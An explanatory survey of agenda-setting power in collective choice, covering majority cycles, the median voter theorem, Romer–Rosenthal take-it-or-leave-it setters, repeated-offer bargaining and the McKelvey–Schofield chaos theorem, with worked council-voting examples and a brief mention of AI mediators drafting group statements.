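# Agenda-setting power and control of the menu in collective choice

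## What is agenda power, and which ideas about voting does it rest on?

Agenda power is the ability to influence a group's decision by setting its agenda (the options it votes on and the order and form of the votes) or the fallback if a proposal fails. Anyone who decides all or part of the agenda, such as a committee chair or party leader, is an agenda setter. Agenda power is a topic in social choice theory, the study of collective decision procedures. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* traces the field's central puzzle to the French thinker Nicolas de Condorcet, who pointed out in 1785 that majorities can contradict one another even when every voter is consistent.

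A small example shows the puzzle and how a chair can use it. A town has money for one project, and three councillors rank the options as follows.

| | Ann | Ben | Cara |
|---|---|---|---|
| First choice | library | park | pool |
| Second choice | park | pool | library |
| Third choice | pool | library | park |

Suppose Ann, Ben and Cara are choosing between a library, a park and a pool. Ann and Cara prefer the library to the park, Ann and Ben prefer the park to the pool, and Ben and Cara prefer the pool to the library. Each option therefore beats one rival and loses to the other, a pattern known as a majority cycle. A chair, who has no vote, picks two options for a first vote and then puts the winner against the third. If she wants the library, she starts with the park against the pool. The park wins and then loses to the library. If she wants the park, she starts with the pool against the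 library, and if she wants the pool, she starts with the library against the park. In all three cases the voters have the same preferences and vote honestly, and every vote is decided two to one.

The same thing happens in a group of any size that splits into equal thirds with these rankings. It has also come up in practice. *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions*, a 1978 article, grew out of a large flying club's need to choose its aircraft fleet by majority vote in a single meeting, with a few hundred possible fleets still under consideration. The researchers belonged to the club and had a chance to shape the agenda. They concluded that controlling the agenda can apparently be enough on its own to control the decision, though they did not yet know how wide a range of circumstances this covers.

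### The four levers

The chair's trick uses the order of votes, which is one of four levers of agenda power. Another is the menu, the set of options the group may choose from. If the chair strikes the park, the pool wins; if she strikes the pool, the library wins. Adding an option can also change the result, at least under voting rules that count only first choices. *Complexities of Majority Voting* (Miller 2015), a teaching text on which much of this section draws, gives the example of the 2000 American presidential election, in which Al Gore would almost certainly have carried Florida, and with it the presidency, if Ralph Nader had not been on the ballot there.

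The default, also called the status quo or the reversion point, is what happens if no proposal passes. Suppose the chair puts only the library to a yes-or-no vote. If the site will otherwise become a park, the library passes with the votes of Ann and Cara. If the site will otherwise become a pool, Ben and Cara vote the library down. Only the default differs between the two cases. Defaults are easy to overlook because nobody has to propose them. They also need not keep things as they are. Miller points out that inaction can trigger a reversion to a tax or spending level fixed in advance. The Romer–Rosenthal setter model is about how much a setter gains from an unattractive default when she makes one take-it-or-leave-it offer.

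The last form of agenda power is gatekeeping, the power to keep an issue from coming to a vote. On its own, it can only protect the default, which is enough for a gatekeeper who likes the default. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2022) describes legislatures in which a single chair or party leader acts as gatekeeper for all proposals but cannot dictate policy, because any proposal she lets through still needs a majority.

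Gatekeeping is also the hardest of the four to study, because an issue that never comes up leaves no vote to count. Bachrach and Baratz (1963), in *Decisions and Nondecisions*, criticized the local power studies of their day for looking only at decisions that had actually been made. They coined "nondecision-making" for confining decisions to "safe" issues. The term covers more than a chair's control of the timetable, since it includes manipulating a community's values and myths, which overlaps with changing what people want.

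### Majority preference and the Condorcet winner

All of this rests on the majority relation, which records, for every pair of options, which one a majority prefers. When a majority prefers one option to another, the first "beats" the second. An option that beats every other is a Condorcet winner. The three councillors' preferences don't produce one. But if Cara instead ranked the pool first, the park second and the library last, the park would beat the library with the votes of Ben and Cara, and the pool with the votes of Ann and Ben. The park would then be the Condorcet winner, although only Ben ranks it first.

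Under the amendment procedure, options meet in pairs and the winner of each vote meets the next option. The chair can no longer decide the outcome by ordering the votes, because the park beats every option it meets, whenever it enters. The US Congress and the British, Swedish and Finnish parliaments vote in roughly this way. Much of continental Europe uses the successive procedure instead, in which members vote options up or down one at a time until one gains a majority. A Condorcet winner is less secure under this procedure. If the list runs park, library, pool, and each councillor holds out for a favourite among the options still available, the park fails because only Ben prefers it to both of the others. The library fails next, which leaves the pool. Bredereck, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Parliamentary Voting Procedures*, note that with honest voters the successive procedure guarantees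 a Condorcet winner victory only if it is in one of the last two places on the list.

Three voters can rank three options in 216 combinations, and by Miller's count 12 of these, or 5.6%, produce a cycle and so have no Condorcet winner. With a very large electorate, the share without a Condorcet winner is about 8.8% for three options, about half for eleven, and about 85% for fifty. These figures assume that all rankings are equally likely, which Miller treats as a worst case. Real opinions have structure, and even a little of it makes cycles much rarer. Very few clear examples have turned up in actual votes, partly because parliaments and polls seldom record full rankings. *Strategic voting and agenda control* (Mackie, 2009) reports that even William Riker, the American political scientist who most emphasized the danger from cycles, conceded that cycles nobody has contrived are "quite rare".

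That reassurance fails for one kind of decision. When a group divides a fixed sum among its own members, cycles are everywhere. Suppose three members must split ten units, and the current plan gives them 3, 3 and 4. A plan of 4, 4 and 2 beats it, because the first two members gain. A plan of 2, 5 and 3 beats that one, because the second and third members gain. The original plan beats the last, because the first and third members do better under it. Miller shows that whenever one division beats another, there is a third that completes a cycle.

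### The median voter and the spatial model

The structure that most reliably rules out cycles is a line. Let the councillors decide how much to spend on the library, with Ann favouring 1 million, Ben 2 million and Cara 5 million. These favourite outcomes are their ideal points. Assume also that, on either side of the ideal point, each of them likes an amount less the further away it is. Preferences of this kind are single-peaked. (The assumption leaves open how Ben compares 1 million with 3 million, which lie on opposite sides of his peak.)

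Ben is the median voter, since Ann wants less and Cara wants more. Any amount above 2 million loses to 2 million because Ann and Ben both prefer the smaller sum, and any amount below it loses because Ben and Cara both prefer the larger one. So 2 million is the Condorcet winner. The Scottish economist Duncan Black proved that with an odd number of voters and single-peaked preferences, there are no cycles and the median voter's favourite beats every other option. The average of the three preferred amounts doesn't matter, so 2 million would still win if Cara wanted 50 million.

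When the options lie on a line, a chair cannot change the result by reordering the pairwise votes, as long as the median voter's favourite is on the menu. But a chair who decides which amounts come to a vote can leave out that favourite, 2 million, and the theorem does not prevent this.

The spatial model extends this to several issues at once. Policies are points on a line or in a space with one dimension for each issue, and voters prefer points nearer their ideal point. Miller (2014), in *The Spatial Model of Social Choice and Voting*, presents it as the common framework for theories of legislatures and elections. With two issues, the median result no longer holds. Suppose the councillors set library spending and road spending together, and their three ideal points form a triangle. If a package does not lie on the straight line between Ann's ideal point and Ben's, there is another package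 that both like better, and the same is true for the other two pairs. No point lies on all three sides of a triangle, so every package loses to some other package and there is no Condorcet winner. McKelvey (1976), in *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control*, concluded that a setter can then lead voters to almost any policy if they vote for the option they prefer at each step without looking ahead.

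### Sincere and sophisticated voting

So far the councillors have voted sincerely, backing the option they prefer at each step without looking ahead. Sophisticated voters consider the final outcome each choice will lead to. Under the original rankings, the chair who wants the library opens with park against pool. Ben can see that the park would then lose to the library, his last choice, while the pool, his second choice, would beat it. So he votes for the pool over the park, his favourite. The pool wins the first vote with his and Cara's support, then beats the library.

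A chair who expects this can open with library against pool and hold back the park. In the final vote, the park would beat the pool but lose to the library, so the opening vote is really a choice between park and library. Ann and Cara prefer the library, so they vote for it in the opening round and it goes on to win. With three options in a cycle, foresight changes which agenda the chair needs, but she can still get what she wants.

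The best-known real example comes from the US Congress in the 1950s. Representative Adam Clayton Powell of Harlem repeatedly proposed to amend bills for federal school aid so that states with segregated schools would get nothing. On the usual reading, Miller explains, Congress contained three blocs, none of them a majority:

- Northern Democrats liked the amended bill best, then the plain bill, then no bill.
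- Southern Democrats liked the plain bill best, then no bill, then the amended bill.
- Republicans liked no bill best, then the amended bill, then the plain bill.

Congress voted on the amendment first and then on the bill. Northern Democrats and Republicans passed the amendment, but Southern Democrats and Republicans then defeated the amended bill, leaving the default in place. If the Northern Democrats had looked ahead, they would have voted down an amendment they believed in and passed the plain bill with Southern help. Miller adds that such a vote might have badly hurt them with their constituents, which is one reason legislators do not always vote as the theory of sophisticated voting predicts.

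Nobody recorded these rankings, so scholars inferred them from votes and speeches. Republicans may have preferred the plain bill to the amended one and voted for the Powell amendment only to defeat the whole bill. If so, there was no cycle, and the plain bill was a Condorcet winner that lost.

Sincere voting can leave a group with an outcome that every member likes less than another available one. Suppose the original list gains a fourth project, an unheated pool, which each councillor ranks immediately below the heated one. The chair first pairs the heated pool with the park, and the park wins. The library then beats the park, and the unheated pool beats the library because Ben and Cara prefer any pool to a library. The council ends up with an unheated pool, although all three members would rather have the heated one. An outcome is Pareto-dominated when somebody prefers another feasible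 outcome to it and nobody has the opposite preference, so the unheated pool is Pareto-dominated by the heated one. The feasible outcomes that are not Pareto-dominated make up the Pareto frontier. Miller sets out a result that sophisticated voters under the amendment procedure always reach an outcome on the frontier. This only modestly limits the chair's power, because the heated pool, the park and the library all lie on the frontier and the chair can still steer the council among them.

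### Persuasion and vote buying

Agenda power can be tested by changing only the agenda while keeping everyone's ranking fixed. If the result changes, the agenda caused the change. Persuasion, by contrast, changes the rankings. When Cara moved the library to the bottom of her list, perhaps because Ben persuaded her, the majority relation changed, and the chair could no longer defeat the park by reordering pairwise votes.

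Vote buying attaches a payment to a person's vote without changing their view of the projects. The border with agenda power is less clear here, because a setter can write the payment into the proposal, for example as a road for a wavering member's district. That counts as agenda power, since the road is part of an option everybody votes on. Ali and colleagues find that merely being able to add such benefits to a series of proposals can give a setter complete control, even though in their model she ends up paying nobody. Members can also trade votes, each supporting the other on the issue the other cares about more. Such deals need trust, because each side gains by breaking its promise once the other has kept it.

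The distinction between persuasion and agenda power is hardest to apply when someone drafts the options as text, since the wording affects both what people can choose and how they see it. AI systems now do this drafting for groups. *Habermolt* (2026) describes AI mediators that synthesise hundreds or thousands of opinions, more than any human facilitator could handle. Some of these systems write the consensus statement that the group then judges. *Agora* (2026) cites proposals to use AI in citizens' assemblies for tasks ranging from supporting agenda-setting to writing the final statement. It also cites other researchers' worry that this would concentrate too much interpretive power.

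## How far can a take-it-or-leave-it proposer move the outcome?

The median voter's favourite budget beats every other budget in a majority vote, but only if somebody proposes it. Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, worked out what happens when one person makes the only proposal and wants to spend more than the median voter does. They thought many public spending decisions were closer to this kind of monopoly than to what economists had mostly assumed, which was that rival candidates compete for the median voter and spending settles at that voter's ideal. A school board or a public works bureau, for example, draws up a budget, residents vote yes or no, and nobody else may propose an alternative. The paper cites a count of 22 American states that required referendums on local school taxes and budgets.

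### The setter's problem

The model has a single vote on one number, the level of collective spending *E*. Each voter has single-peaked preferences over *E* that account for the taxes he would pay. The law fixes the default in advance, for example at zero or at last year's budget, and the setter cannot change it. The setter knows every voter's preferences. Everybody votes, and a voter votes yes if he likes the proposal at least as much as the default.

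The setter wants the largest budget she can get. Romer and Rosenthal took this motive from the economist William Niskanen, who modelled bureaucrats as budget-maximizers. They did not think it required bad faith. A school superintendent may sincerely believe that more schooling is good for the town.

Let *b*ᵢ(*E*) equal 1 if voter *i* votes yes to *E* and 0 if he votes no. With *n* voters, the setter's problem is:

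maximize *E*, subject to *b*₁(*E*) + *b*₂(*E*) + … + *b*ₙ(*E*) ≥ *n*/2

The default affects the setter's power only by changing who votes yes. If the default is at or above the median voter's ideal budget, no majority will vote for anything larger, so the setter keeps the default. If it is below that ideal, lowering the default never reduces the budget that passes and usually increases it.

Any budget above 25 that passes against a default of 25 also passes against a default of 10, and a larger one may pass too. Suppose a voter would choose a budget of 70 over a default of 25. His ideal point must be above 25, since otherwise 70 would be farther above it than 25. A default of 10 is therefore worse for him than 25, so he also votes for 70 over 10. The same reasoning applies to every other yes vote.

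### A worked example

Suppose the town votes on its library budget on a scale from 0 to 100. Ann's ideal is 30, Ben's is 40 and Cara's is 50, and each judges a budget only by its distance from that ideal. The library director makes the proposal and wants 100.

Ben accepts any budget that is no further from 40 than the default is. His limit is therefore 80 minus the default, which is equally far from 40 on the other side. *Voting with Random Proposers* (2024) gives the general formula as twice the median ideal minus the default, cut off at the ends of the scale. Ann's limit is lower and Cara's is higher, so the director can go as far as Ben's limit.

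| Default | Budget after the vote | Distance from Ben's ideal |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 40 |
| 10 | 70 | 30 |
| 25 | 55 | 15 |
| 40 | 40 (default stays) | 0 |
| 50 | 50 (default stays) | 10 |

When the default is below 40, lowering it by one unit raises the approved budget by one unit. Ben is no better off after the vote, because the approved budget is exactly as far from his ideal as the default was. With a default of 0, a budget of 80 passes with the votes of Ben and Cara. (The model assumes that Ben votes yes when he is indifferent. A director who didn't want to rely on that would ask for 79.) All three voters would rather have 50, so 80 is Pareto-dominated if only the voters' preferences count.

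Foresight doesn't help the voters, because there is only one vote and sincere and sophisticated voters behave alike. Letting anyone move an amendment would help them, because 40 would then win whatever the default. The default should therefore affect budgets only where a setter controls the proposal. Romer and Rosenthal planned to test this on school budget votes in Oregon.

The example also shows why voters may gain by letting an agency spend some money without their approval. If the law guarantees the library 25, the director ends up with 55. If she needs approval for all spending, she gets 80, which all three voters like less. Romer and Rosenthal call this result "seemingly perverse". It happens because the approval requirement, which looks like protection for voters, also means that a no vote closes the library.

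The director can hold only one vote here. If each approved policy became the default for the next proposal, she could do even better, as the setter does in the legislatures that Ali and colleagues model.

### The bridge example

Ben is decisive at every default below 40 because the three voters' preferences are symmetric. Romer and Rosenthal drop that assumption in their own example. A highway department wants to replace an old bridge, which it must demolish to build the new one, and asks three voters to approve the cost. Voter 1 wants the cheapest new bridge and voter 3 the most expensive. For simplicity, all three are equally satisfied with the old one.

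For any quality of the old bridge, each voter has a largest budget he would accept. The department needs two votes out of three, so the largest budget it can pass is the middle of these three limits. A voter's limit depends on his ideal budget and on how quickly his satisfaction falls once spending passes it. When the old bridge is very bad, voter 1 has the highest limit even though he wants the cheapest bridge, and voter 2's limit decides the outcome. As the old bridge improves, the decisive voter changes to voter 1, then 3, then 2, and finally 1 again. Niskanen had treated the group with middling demand as decisive, but Romer and Rosenthal argue that this holds only for preferences of a special form.

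If the old bridge is bad enough, the approved budget exceeds even voter 3's ideal, so all three would vote for a cut if anyone offered them one. In ordinary cost-benefit analysis, the best size for a new bridge doesn't depend on the condition of the old one, as long as a new one is worth building at all. But when the department controls the proposal, the town spends more on the new bridge if the old one is in worse condition.

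The example also shows an advantage of having a setter. The old bridge is not a point on the scale of new spending, so the median voter theorem does not guarantee a Condorcet winner. Over a range of qualities, voters 1 and 3 prefer the old bridge to voter 2's favourite new one, and majority preferences contain a cycle. Open competition between proposals would then have no stable result, whereas a setter always produces a decision. Romer and Rosenthal considered this a real advantage, though they conceded that the efficiency of controlled agendas may be "troubling".

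Romer and Rosenthal also drew a warning from the model about the Government Economy and Spending Reform Act of 1976, a bill then before the US Congress. The bill, meant to eliminate outdated programmes, would have required a review of federal programmes from a base of zero every five years. They argued, while saying that this went beyond their formal results, that zero is a very bad default for a programme most members want to keep, and that a budget-maximizing agency benefits from such a default. They thought the risk was greatest if committees, swamped with reviews, stopped examining each request closely. As long as agencies write the proposals, they argued, a default above zero would control spending better.

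### Setters who prefer to propose nothing

Real setters rarely want an unlimited budget. Romer and Rosenthal also consider an agenda controlled by the group with the highest ideal point, and find that little changes. A setter who could pass more than she wants proposes what she wants. Suppose the library director's ideal is 60. If the default is 20 or less, she proposes 60 and gets it. If it is between 20 and 40, Ben won't accept 60, so she gets 80 minus the default, as before.

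When the default is between 40 and 60, the proposer wants a larger budget and Ben wants a smaller one. Suppose the default is 55. The proposer would like 60, but Ann, Ben and Cara would all vote it down. Ben would vote for a budget between 25 and 55, but any budget below 55 is further from 60 than the default is. So she proposes nothing, and the budget stays at 55 even though all three voters would prefer 50. The budget also stays unchanged at every other default in this range. Above 60, she and Ben both want a cut, so she proposes 60 and it passes.

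A gatekeeper has less power when it cannot control what happens to a bill after releasing it. Suppose a committee with an ideal of 60 decides whether the budget comes to the floor, where members can amend it freely. Any bill it releases ends up at 40, so the committee blocks a vote for every default between 40 and 80. At a default of 70, it does so even though the committee and all three voters would prefer 60. The floor would do better, and the committee no worse, if the committee could veto the final bill instead of controlling whether it reaches the floor. The floor would then pass 50, which is as good for the committee as 70 and much closer to Ben's ideal.

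A take-it-or-leave-it proposer has the stronger position because nobody can amend her proposal, and many institutions create such proposers. *A Carrot and Stick Approach to Agenda-Setting* (Dahm and Glazer, 2015) lists several, including the "closed rule", under which the US House of Representatives votes on a bill without amendments, and the fast-track procedure for trade agreements. Governments in many parliamentary systems can make a bill a question of confidence. In 1995, members of Italy's lower house proposed more than 150 amendments to the budget, but the prime minister called a confidence vote and the budget passed without the amendments.

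Dahm and Glazer think Romer and Rosenthal underestimate such setters' power, because a setter who stays in office can also punish opponents. In their model, a setter proposes one policy in each of two periods. Each policy costs a dollar, paid for by equal taxes on three legislators. In the second period he needs two votes, so he can refund the tax to two legislators and keep the third one's share. Anyone who opposes him in the first period can expect to be the one left out, so all three may vote for a first policy that leaves each of them worse off than no policy. The threat depends on his discretion over future benefits, and it weakens when legislators are entitled to those benefits whatever he proposes.

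### Setters who do not know what voters want

Romer and Rosenthal's setter knows the largest proposal that will pass. Suppose instead that a library director knows only that the median voter's ideal budget is either 30 or 50, with equal chances, and that the default is 0. A median voter at 30 accepts up to 60, and one at 50 accepts up to 100. A proposal of 60 is certain to pass, while a proposal of 100 has an even chance of leaving the library with nothing, so it yields 50 on average. If the director values each unit of budget equally, she proposes 60. She would propose 100 only if she thought the higher ideal had a better than 60% chance.

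If the proposer knew the median ideal, she would get 60 in one case and 100 in the other, or 80 on average, so not knowing it lowers her average budget by 20. Much of the benefit goes to a median voter whose ideal is 50, who gets a budget of 60 instead of 100.

A better default can lead the setter to take more risk. With a default of 20, the two limits are 40 and 80. Proposing 40 gives her 40 for certain, while proposing 80 gives her either 80 or 20, an average of 50. So she proposes 80, and voters reject it half the time. When the setter knows voters' preferences, a proposal never fails in this model, so uncertainty is one explanation for the referendums that setters lose. Romer and Rosenthal (1979), in *Bureaucrats Versus Voters*, extended the model to cover uncertain turnout and setters who exploit a sequence of elections.

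### Coming back with another offer

A director who loses on 100 can try again with 60. But a median voter at 50 who expects this will vote down 100 and wait, because he likes 60 far better. The economist Ronald Coase made the same argument in 1972 about a monopolist who sells a durable good. Buyers who expect a price cut hold out for it, so the seller competes with her own future offers and loses her monopoly power. Applied to voting, the argument implies that a setter who can always return with another proposal might be no better off than one who can only offer 60.

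The proposer can get around this because voters, unlike buyers, can find an offer too low as well as too high. *Sequential Veto Bargaining with Incomplete Information* (Ali, Kartik and Kleiner 2022) studies a proposer who can make offers indefinitely to a single veto player whose ideal point he doesn't know. Suppose her ideal is 40 or 60, the default is 0, and the proposer wants 100. If he knew her ideal, he would get 80 from a player at 40 and 100 from a player at 60. If he starts high and works down, he can't do better than 80, since a player at 60 will wait for 80 instead of accepting 100.

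The proposer starts with an offer just under 20. A player whose ideal is 40 accepts, because 20 is closer to her ideal than the default is and she can expect nothing better later. A player whose ideal is 60 is equally far from 20 and 100, so she turns down an offer just below 20. The proposer learns from her refusal that her ideal is 60. He then offers 100 and has no reason to lower it, because he knows she will accept it in the end. This strategy, called leapfrogging, gives him a better average outcome than a flat offer of 80 when he thinks the chance that her ideal is 60 is above 75%. At 90%, he gets about 92 on average.

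The three economists prove a more general version of this result, in which a patient proposer does about as well as one who could commit in advance to a plan of offers. They also find other equilibria (patterns of play in which no one gains by changing only their own strategy). In these, the proposer starts with a high proposal but quickly concedes, and the veto player ends up close to her ideal unless her ideal is extreme. The outcome therefore depends on what each side expects of the other, and in some cases the proposer would do better with a single offer.

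With several voters, the setter can also exploit their inability to coordinate. *Monopoly agenda control with privately informed voters* (Evdokimov, 2024) considers a setter who wants as large a policy as possible and keeps proposing until a required number of voters accept. The state is either low or high, and every voter wants more spending in the high state (for instance, because the town is growing). The setter can't observe the state, but each voter has a private signal of it. After a rejection, everyone sees how each voter voted. Evdokimov finds the highest average payoff the setter can reach when players are very patient and signals are almost perfectly accurate.

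Suppose the setter needs two of three votes, which makes Ben decisive. Ben's ideal is 30 in the low state and 50 in the high state, the states are equally likely, and the default is 0. The theorems then give these results.

| Situation | Budget, low state | Budget, high state | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| The setter knows the state | 60 | 100 | 80 |
| One offer, state unknown | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Repeated offers, all signals equally accurate | 60 | 100 | 80 |
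| Repeated offers, Ben's signal far more accurate than the others' | 60 | 60 | 60 |

When all signals are equally accurate, the setter does as well as if she had known the state from the start. She proposes almost 100. In the high state, Ben and Cara would both gain if they both voted no, since that would convince her that the state was low and she would reduce her offer to 60. But if only Ben votes no, his vote and Cara's cancel out, the setter learns nothing, and she proposes the same budget again. His no vote would only cause a delay, so he votes yes, and Cara votes yes for the same reason.

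If Ben's signal is far more accurate than the others', his no outweighs Cara's yes and the setter lowers the proposal to 60. Ben therefore rejects anything higher, as we would expect from Coase's argument. If Cara has the best signal, the result depends on how much she wants to spend, because she compares the proposal with the 60 that would follow her refusal. In the high state, the setter gets no more than 60 if Cara's ideal is 60, gets 80 if it is 70, and gets the full 100 if it is 80 or more. The setter does better when the voters disagree more.

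A stricter voting rule can also help the setter. Suppose Cara's ideal in the high state is still 70, but all three votes are now necessary, which makes Ann decisive. If Ann's ideal is 25 in the low state and 48 in the high state, the last offer the setter would fall back on drops from 60 to 50. Cara likes 50 less than 60, so in the high state she will now accept up to 90 instead of 80. The setter loses 10 in the low state and gains 10 in the high state, and so comes out ahead if the high state is more likely. Romer and Rosenthal's logic applies again, with the expected last offer serving as the default.

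Evdokimov's figures are upper limits. The model has many equilibria, and the analysis considers only those in which offers fall over time, then picks the best one for the setter. To simplify the mathematics, the model also replaces each voter after every round with an identical one who has a fresh signal. The most restrictive assumption is probably that voters cannot talk to one another. In the equal-signals case, Ben and Cara fail only because they can't agree to refuse together, which members of a small committee could easily do.

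Whether the right to try again helps the setter also depends on her beliefs. If Ben has the best signal and the high state has a 90% chance, a single offer of 100 earns her 90 on average, while repeated offers earn 60. She would be better off if she could promise never to come back. By contrast, Rosenthal and Zame (2022) find in *Sequential referenda with sophisticated voters* that a setter with exactly two chances always does at least as well as a setter with one. The difference probably lies in the deadline. With two rounds, voters know the second offer is final, whereas a setter who can always return cannot threaten them with a final offer. Rosenthal and Zame also find that voters may gain from the second chance, since both sides can be better off than under the default.

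### Voters who cannot judge the proposal

In all these models, voters know exactly what they are voting on. If they don't, a moderate proposal may win no more votes than an extreme one, which removes the setter's reason to moderate. Lupia (1992) shows that, under certain conditions, any uncertainty among voters reduces a referendum with a single proposer to a choice between the status quo and the proposer's favourite policy. Neither option needs to be close to what the median voter wants, and fully informed voters might choose the one that loses.

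Voters who know that a proposer chooses what suits him may refuse even good proposals. Ali, Mihm and Siga (2026), in *The Cherry-Picking Trap*, model a proposer who privately sees a set of workable policies and offers one to a responder. In their example, a policy of type *x* is worth *x* to the proposer and 2 − *x* to the responder, and the default is worth 0 to both. The values of *x* are random with an average of 1, and a policy picked at random benefits both sides about 86% of the time. But if the responder can never check what she is approving, the proposer picks the largest *x* available. With three policies to choose from, the largest *x* averages 1.83, and she still gains on average by accepting. With four, it averages 2.08, and she does better to reject everything.

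Now suppose there are eight policies and the responder has a one-in-four chance of being able to judge the proposal. In equilibrium, about 84% of proposals would benefit both sides, but a responder who can't judge the proposal accepts only about 17% of the time, and only about 34% of proposals pass overall. If she always accepted, he would more often propose policies that don't benefit her. The proposer's average payoff is 0.58. If he let a random draw choose the policy instead, she would always accept, and he would get 0.90.

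Romer and Rosenthal's setter gains from being the only one who chooses the proposal, but the proposer here would gain by giving up that choice. The problem gets worse as the number of policies grows. The share of proposals that benefit both sides approaches 100%, but the share that pass falls towards 25%, which is the chance that the responder can judge the proposal for herself.

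## Can a series of majority votes be led to any outcome?

When a group decides a single number and each voter prefers numbers closer to their own ideal, every proposal that passes is closer to the median ideal than the policy it replaces. A setter therefore can't pull the outcome away from the median voter by calling more votes. This result doesn't hold when the group decides two issues.

McKelvey proved in 1976 that, in the spatial model with two or more issues and no Condorcet winner, a finite series of proposals leads from any policy X to any policy Y, with a majority preferring each proposal to the one before it. Y can be arbitrarily extreme, and even worse than X for every voter. Another series leads back from Y to X, so all policies belong to one majority cycle. A setter can use such a series on sincere voters if she knows their preferences and can keep making proposals.

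In 1978 the political scientist Norman Schofield replaced the assumption that voters judge policies by distance with the weaker one that each voter's satisfaction changes smoothly as policy changes. He also worked out when a setter could move policy along a continuous path, with a majority approving each tiny step. McKelvey (1979), in *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models*, then showed that a majority path connects almost any two policies as long as preferences are continuous and no two voters have the same preferences locally. The political scientist Jeffrey Banks later corrected mistakes in some of Schofield's proofs. Writers often call the combined result the McKelvey–Schofield chaos theorem. *The Condorcet Dimension of Metric Spaces* (2024) states the theorem with the condition that the setter can add suitable intermediate policies to the agenda.

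### Why a Condorcet winner is rare

The theorem would matter little if groups usually had a Condorcet winner. In 1967 the American economist Charles Plott showed that this requires a lot of symmetry among voters' ideal points. Suppose there is an odd number of voters, each prefers policies closer to their own ideal point, and no two have the same ideal point. A policy is then a Condorcet winner only if it is one voter's ideal point and the other voters can be paired so that the two ideal points in each pair lie in exactly opposite directions from it.

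For example, suppose five councillors have ideal points at (5, 5), (0, 5), (10, 5), (5, 0) and (5, 8), and the current policy is (5, 5). The councillor at (5, 5) votes against any change. A proposal closer to (0, 5) is further from (10, 5), and one closer to (5, 0) is further from (5, 8), so at most one member of each pair votes for it, and it gets at most two of the five votes. The members of a pair don't have to be equally far from (5, 5), as (5, 0) and (5, 8) show.

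Now suppose the councillor at (0, 5) comes to prefer (0, 6). The straight line from there to (10, 5) passes a little above (5, 5). Moving the policy from (5, 5) to the nearest point on that line brings it closer to the councillors at (0, 6), (10, 5) and (5, 8). Those three are a majority, so (5, 5) loses, and no other policy becomes the Condorcet winner.

A much smaller change of mind would have done the same, so in several dimensions a Condorcet winner exists only by coincidence. Tovey (1991), in *The Instability of Instability*, summarizes earlier results showing that with three or more issues, or with two issues and an odd number of voters, the arrangements of ideal points that have an unbeaten policy have measure zero. Ideal points drawn at random therefore almost never produce one. With two issues and an even number of voters, ties can keep a policy unbeaten, and four voters always have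 one. But Tovey proved that for 22 voters drawn at random, the chance of an unbeaten policy is already below 1%.

Large electorates face the same difficulty. *Conditions for Voting Equilibria in Continuous Voter Distributions* (McKelvey, Ordeshook and Ungar, 1980) extends Plott's condition to a continuous distribution of voters. For a policy to be an equilibrium, the share of voters who want to move from it in any range of directions must equal the share who want to move in the opposite range. *Pairwise Symmetry Conditions for Voting Equilibria* (Matthews, 1980) derives similar pairing conditions for a wider class of voting rules that treat all voters alike.

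### A path to a policy nobody wants

Ann, Ben and Cara are now setting library and road spending together. Each policy is a pair of numbers giving the change in library spending and the change in road spending, in units of 100,000. Ann wants no change, (0, 0). Ben wants (10, 0) and Cara wants (5, 8.66). Their ideal points form an equilateral triangle with sides of length 10. The current plan is at its centre, (5, 2.89), which is 5.77 from each ideal point.

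The chair makes three proposals, one at a time. The table shows how far each councillor's ideal point is from the current policy and from the proposal.

| Current policy | Proposal | Ann | Ben | Cara | Votes for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 2.89) | (5, −2.8) | 5.77 → 5.73 | 5.77 → 5.73 | 5.77 → 11.46 | Ann, Ben |
| (5, −2.8) | (14.8, 2.9) | 5.73 → 15.08 | 5.73 → 5.61 | 11.46 → 11.37 | Ben, Cara |
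| (14.8, 2.9) | (−4.8, 14.1) | 15.08 → 14.89 | 5.61 → 20.44 | 11.37 → 11.21 | Ann, Cara |

The council has now cut library spending by 4.8 and raised road spending by 14.1. None of the three wanted any library cut, and even Cara wanted to raise road spending by only 8.66. The final policy is 14.89 from Ann's ideal, 20.44 from Ben's and 11.21 from Cara's, so all three prefer the plan they started with.

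Each councillor was on the winning side in two of the three votes. Ann's two wins brought policy closer to her ideal by 0.04 and 0.19, but her one defeat moved it 9.35 further away. The result of a majority vote depends on who gains, not how much, so the chair can give two councillors a small gain each time and impose a large loss on the third.

To find each proposal, she chooses two councillors and reflects the current policy across the line through their ideal points. Each councillor's ideal point is equally far from the reflected point and the current policy, so both councillors are indifferent between the two. She then moves the proposal slightly back towards the line, which makes it better for both, and they vote yes. Reflecting (5, 2.89) across the line through Ann and Ben gives (5, −2.89), so she proposes (5, −2.8). Reflecting that across the line through Ben and Cara gives about (14.9,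 2.9), and she proposes (14.8, 2.9). Reflecting that across the line through Ann and Cara gives about (−4.9, 14.3), and she proposes (−4.8, 14.1).

If she keeps going, always reflecting the policy across the side of the triangle farthest from it, each vote moves the policy at least 2.8 further from the centre. She can also reach any target by first moving policy so far out that a majority would prefer the target, and then proposing it. From (−4.8, 14.1), for instance, any policy within 9.1 of the centre would win the next vote.

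A less extreme target may need only one intermediate vote. Suppose the chair shares Ben's ideal, (10, 0). If she proposes it first, it loses, because Ann and Cara are 5.77 from the current plan and 10 from Ben's ideal. But if she first gets the council to accept (5, −2.8), Cara is 11.46 from the new plan, so she and Ben vote for (10, 0) and it passes.

### What the theorem leaves open

McKelvey's theorem establishes that a path of majority votes exists between any two policies, but somebody still has to find the path and make the proposals in the right order. The theorem doesn't predict that legislatures will wander from policy to policy, and scholars disagree about how often cycles occur in practice. In *Equilibrium, Disequilibrium, and the General Possibility of a Science of Politics*, Fiorina and Shepsle complained that the chaos theorems had caused "much mischief". They argued that a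 scientific study of politics does not depend on the existence of a majority-rule equilibrium.

The chair in the example also has advantages that many real chairs lack, several of which Feld, Grofman and Miller (1989) point out in *Limits on Agenda Control in Spatial Voting Games*. She knows everybody's preferences exactly. She reveals her proposals one at a time, so the councillors have no real alternative to voting sincerely. She can hold as many votes as she likes, on proposals as far apart as she likes.

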